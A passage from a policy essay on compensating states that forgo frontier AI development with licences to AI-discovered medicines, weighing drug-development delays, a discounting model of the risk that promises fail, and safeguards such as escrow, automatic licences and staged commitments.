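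Copying **biologics** often requires the original company's help as well as a patent licence, as attempts to copy mRNA vaccines showed. The copies may also not be much cheaper. In 2013 Roche gave up its Indian patent on trastuzumab, an antibody for breast cancer, but the copy that the Indian company Biocon launched the next year was only about 25 per cent cheaper. More competitors can bring prices down further, but each must prove that its version closely matches the original. In October 2025 the FDA proposed to stop requiring large comparative trials for many of these copies. If the forgoing state's regulator did the same, a licence would be worth more.

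Patents matter less for access to seeds, as Golden Rice's long delays despite free licences showed. Even when a variety is approved and popular, farmers may need credit to buy seed and fertilizer before the harvest. A patent licence would matter more where local breeders could quickly add the patented trait to popular varieties and the country had already approved similar crops.

The effect of patents on access to **industrial processes** varies more. In 2007 the American legal scholar John Barton found that patents were generally not a serious barrier in solar panels, wind turbines and biofuels, because alternative technologies competed with each other. But in the 1990s Indian chemical firms struggled to obtain the technology for ozone-safe refrigerants because a few foreign companies controlled it. The AI-designed processes most worth licensing would therefore be those with no good alternative.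 A factory would still need capital, reliable electricity and engineers. It often has to export to reach an efficient scale, so a licence for a cheaper way to make batteries should also cover the countries the factory exports to.

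## Giving up AI development now for discoveries that come later

The losses from forgoing frontier AI begin as soon as a state signs the agreement. Investors build their data centres elsewhere, researchers leave for countries with more ambitious projects, and the state gives up the income and influence that its own AI might have brought. The medicines it expects in return may not exist yet. A project that begins on the day of signing takes about fifteen years to go through discovery, trials and approval and start licensed production.

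### How long a new medicine takes

The table gives recent times for each stage. The trial and review times come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and cover 2011 to 2020. The Novartis figures come from *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From project start to a drug candidate | 1.5 to 2 years at Novartis, down from 3 |
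| Animal tests and preparation for human trials | About 1 year for rentosertib |
| Phase I | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years |
| Licensed copies | 16 months after approval for lenacapavir; about 3 years after licensing for dolutegravir |

Developing a medicine takes roughly 14 to 17 years in total, though some are quicker. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* found that clinical development took a median of 7.3 years, ranging from eight months for two COVID-19 vaccines to more than 18 years for an antibiotic.

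According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024 and equal to the 2022 peak. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) adds that the gaps between trials grew by three months. A good part of the ten years is therefore waiting that isn't biologically necessary.

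### How far AI could shorten the wait

AI has made early discovery faster. Novo Nordisk told Reuters that it now needs about three rounds of designing and testing molecules instead of eight, and that each takes four weeks instead of eight. That cuts the work from 64 weeks to about 12, but saves only one year of a fifteen-year development process. Waqas Haque, a University of Chicago cancer doctor who helped count the AI-enabled drugs in trials, told Reuters he did not expect them to win approval any sooner, because human trials and regulators remain bottlenecks.

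Amodei is far more optimistic in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that AI will achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He expects these systems to direct experiments as well as analyse data, and to invent research tools like gene editing at ten times the present rate.

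Amodei also thinks a drug could get through trials and approval in about a year. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Statistics partly support this, since a trial needs about a quarter as many patients if a drug's effect doubles. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and believes they could have done it in about two months.

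But the vaccines had unusual advantages. Governments paid for factories before they had trial results, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trials produced results within months. Kidney disease progresses slowly, so a trial of even an excellent tablet would take a year or more to show that it protects the kidneys, and longer to reveal rare side effects. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also expect AI to bring a century of technological progress within a decade, but they name drug development as a field where slow experiments will hold progress back.

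AI-designed drugs still fail in mid-stage trials about as often as other drugs. Santoro (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis in which 80 to 90 per cent of them passed Phase I but only about 40 per cent passed Phase II, the usual rate. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found a similar pattern at small companies. According to Santoro, AI can now design a molecule that blocks a given protein but often cannot predict whether doing so will help the patient. A state that forgoes frontier AI could wait six years after the first human dose to learn that a promised drug does not work.

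Faster regulators can shorten the wait for new drugs only a little. The FDA's review time has already fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026). In September 2026 the FDA (2026) opened a pilot programme to get drugs into human testing sooner. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports that rare-disease drugs spent a median of 7.2 years in development on the agency's faster tracks and 8.2 years otherwise. The difference may be because the faster group contained better drugs.

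OpenAI cites an estimate that AI could cut the time spent in trials by more than 20 per cent, or about two years. Sanofi says it has already saved at least a year on an asthma drug by skipping a dose-finding study. Savings of this size look realistic for the next few years. One-year trials would require much better drugs than today's, and regulators willing to accept shorter studies.

Amodei could still be right about the amount of progress even if he is wrong about trials. A thousand drugs that each take ten years could all arrive in the tenth year. *Timelines of translational science* also found that a new kind of technology took a median of 36 years to produce its first approved drug, 29 of them before human trials. AI might shorten that early period greatly. A forgoing state would then get more and better medicines but still have to wait for each one.

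### A simple model of the delay

Suppose the licences are worth *B* a year to a state that forgoes frontier AI, starting *T* years after it signs. The discount rate, *r*, is the share of its value that a benefit loses with each year of delay, and *h* is the yearly chance that the promise fails. The model gives the largest yearly cost, *c*, that the state should accept.

If the state can resume AI development when the promise fails, its cost and its benefit both end at that moment. The expected cost over all future years, in today's money, is *c*/(*r* + *h*). The benefit has the same form but starts *T* years later, so it is worth *B* × e^(−(*r* + *h*)*T*)/(*r* + *h*). The two are equal when

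*c* = *B* × e^(−(*r* + *h*)*T*)

With a discount rate of 5 per cent and a ten-year wait, the limit is 0.61*B* if the promise is certain and 0.37*B* if it has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year. If the state cannot resume AI development when the promise fails, it continues to bear the cost, so its total cost rises to *c*/*r* and the limit falls to 0.18*B*. For the kidney tablet, which would save a middle-income state $285 million a year, the three limits are about $173 million, $105 million and $52 million.

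The wait depends heavily on how far a medicine has come when the state signs:

| Medicine's stage at signing | Wait | No risk of failure | 5% yearly risk, state can resume | 5% yearly risk, state cannot resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2 years | 0.90*B* | 0.82*B* | 0.41*B* |
| Entering Phase III | 6 years | 0.74*B* | 0.55*B* | 0.27*B* |
| Entering Phase II | 10 years | 0.61*B* | 0.37*B* | 0.18*B* |
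| Project not yet begun | 15 years | 0.47*B* | 0.22*B* | 0.11*B* |

Here *B* is an average that allows for drugs that fail in trials, so the state would need the rights to several Phase II drugs to expect one success. The model also assumes that failure is total and permanent, and that costs and benefits never change, so new medicines must replace those whose patents expire.

Two other assumptions make the promise look better than it is. One is that the state can resume AI development for free and at its old position, when in reality it would have lost staff and fallen behind. The other is that it would notice a broken promise immediately. If nothing is due for ten years, the frontier state could give up on the promise in year three without anybody knowing. A state that found out only in year ten would have a limit of 0.32*B* instead of 0.37*B*, even if it could then resume.

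The model leaves out one benefit that could start immediately, which is greater safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that two rival superpowers may each prefer to pause if they are afraid enough of losing control of superintelligence. A forgoing state with the same fear would be somewhat safer as soon as an agreement made the leading powers more careful. Its own restraint would make little difference if it was far from the frontier.

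### Why the promise may weaken over time

Rich countries' unmet promises of technology to least-developed countries, and COVAX's late vaccine deliveries, suggest that *h* would be well above zero from the start. *h* may also rise over time. When the frontier state signs, other countries can still hurt it by restricting trade, withholding chipmaking equipment or resuming their own AI work. But it has to deliver the medicines years later, when AI may have made it richer, better armed and less dependent on others. In the extreme case, it could break any agreement without harm to itself. Forgoing states can foresee this, so they may refuse a deal that both sides sincerely want.

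Suppose the yearly risk of failure is 2 per cent for the first five years and 15 per cent after that. With a ten-year wait, the largest acceptable cost is 0.17*B* if the state can resume AI development and 0.06*B* if it cannot.

Faster AI progress could therefore raise the limit by shortening the wait, but lower it by increasing the yearly risk. If Amodei is right about trials, the wait might fall to three years, and the limit would double to 0.74*B* at a yearly risk of 5 per cent. If the same progress raised that risk to 28 per cent, the limit would fall back to 0.37*B*. For a state that could not resume AI development, a yearly risk of about 12 per cent would be enough to cancel the gain.

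MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to offer them afterwards. In their example, the United States and China each promise that if they reach superintelligence first, they will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them.

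This is a good argument for signing early, but it applies best to countries that could reach superintelligence first. Brazil has almost no chance of doing so, so the United States doesn't need to insure itself against that outcome. Brazil could still ask the United States and China to make it the same promise while neither knows which of them will lead.

Signing an agreement early does not make the winner of the AI race keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI may produce new ways to make binding commitments and enforce treaties. The parties would have to put these in place before one of them became strong enough to refuse.

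Doubts about the promise also make it harder for the leading powers to agree on a pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, for example because the loser also gains from the winner's discoveries. If licences were supposed to give the loser 30 per cent of the winner's gain, a ten-year wait and a 5 per cent risk would reduce that to about 11 per cent in today's terms.

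### Ways to secure the promise

A company can sign licences to a research programme's discoveries before they are made, and leave the licences with a third party in a neutral country that will release them when a drug is approved. The company then cannot reopen the terms after a success. The forgoing state's own courts could enforce the licence against patents granted there, even if the frontier state had abandoned the agreement. But permission to use those patents is also the part of the deal that the state could most easily obtain for itself, through a compulsory licence.

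Know-how is harder to secure because nobody can deposit it before it exists. The contract should require the company to give the third party its production instructions and trial data at the end of each trial phase. A frontier state that feared no penalty could order the company to stop, but it could not easily recover what the third party already held.

With **automatic licences**, the frontier state changes its law so that a medicine's approval automatically brings the licence into force. If an agency had to decide, it might not act, as American agencies' reluctance to use march-in rights shows. If only approval in the frontier state counts, its regulator could delay the licence, or the company could launch the drug elsewhere first. Approval by any of several named regulators would be a safer trigger. A later legislature could still repeal the law, so this remedy offers little protection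 against a frontier state willing to break its promises. The forgoing state could put the same trigger into its own patent law, which would preserve its right to make the drug at home.

Delivering existing medicines early avoids most of the wait. Suppose two medicines would each save the forgoing state $285 million a year for eight years. One already exists, and a local factory can start making it in two years. At a 5 per cent discount rate, and ignoring the small risk before the factory opens, it is worth about $1.7 billion today. The other has not been discovered, is expected in fifteen years and has a 5 per cent yearly risk of failure, so it is worth about $350 million today.

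Early delivery also best protects the forgoing state if the frontier state stops fearing penalties, because the forgoing state's engineers will still know how to produce the drugs. But it costs more, since companies are already earning money from these medicines. The frontier state also risks the forgoing state accepting the medicines and then resuming AI development. Delivering a few medicines each year would limit what either side could lose.

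An **escrow account**, held by a third party, could extend the deposit in the earlier technology-transfer clause to cover the case where the promised medicines never arrive. Suppose forgoing AI costs a state $100 million a year, and the frontier state deposits that amount annually until the medicines arrive. At 5 per cent interest, the account would hold about $1.3 billion after ten years. The frontier state would get the money back if the medicines arrived; otherwise, the forgoing state would receive it as compensation for what it gave up over the decade.

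A deposit of $1.3 billion might not deter a country that AI had made very rich, but it would still compensate the forgoing state, provided the frontier state could not freeze or seize the money. Dollars in an ordinary bank account would be a poor choice if the frontier state were the United States. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Gold or other assets held inside the forgoing state would be safer, with an independent arbitrator deciding who should get them.

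Under **staged commitments**, the forgoing state gradually gives up its capacity to develop AI as it receives the benefits. It might first stop large training runs but keep its researchers and computers for other work, and hand over its most advanced chips only after the first licensed medicines reach patients. In the model with a ten-year wait and a 5 per cent risk, keeping the ability to resume raises the acceptable cost from 0.18*B* to 0.37*B*. Regular deliveries would also expose a broken promise sooner.

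A country with idle chips and experienced staff could restart AI development quickly, so the frontier state gets less security from a deal with it. Larger rewards for such countries might even encourage others to begin AI programmes so that they had something to give up. The ability to restart also protects a country less each year as the frontier state moves further ahead, and a threat to resume would mean little once that lead is decisive.

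### Promises to a much weaker state

No remedy works in every case, since a state with overwhelming military power could seize a deposit or blockade a factory. But such a state would have little reason to break a promise to license medicines, because honouring it would be cheap. On the earlier figures, compensating companies for ten drugs in one middle-income country would cost about $560 million a year. That is less than 0.002 per cent of American GDP, and it would be a smaller share of an economy that AI had enlarged.

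The frontier state is more likely to break its promise if drug companies lobby against the licences, or if threatening to withhold them would help it in another dispute. Still, it would have much less reason to break a promise to license medicines than a promise to share control of its AI, because sharing control would limit its own power.

A cautious government would not rely on such goodwill. If it expects the frontier state to have a decisive lead within five years, it should give up AI development only if what it will receive in those five years justifies doing so. Nearly every medicine that has not already reached Phase III trials would arrive too late to count.
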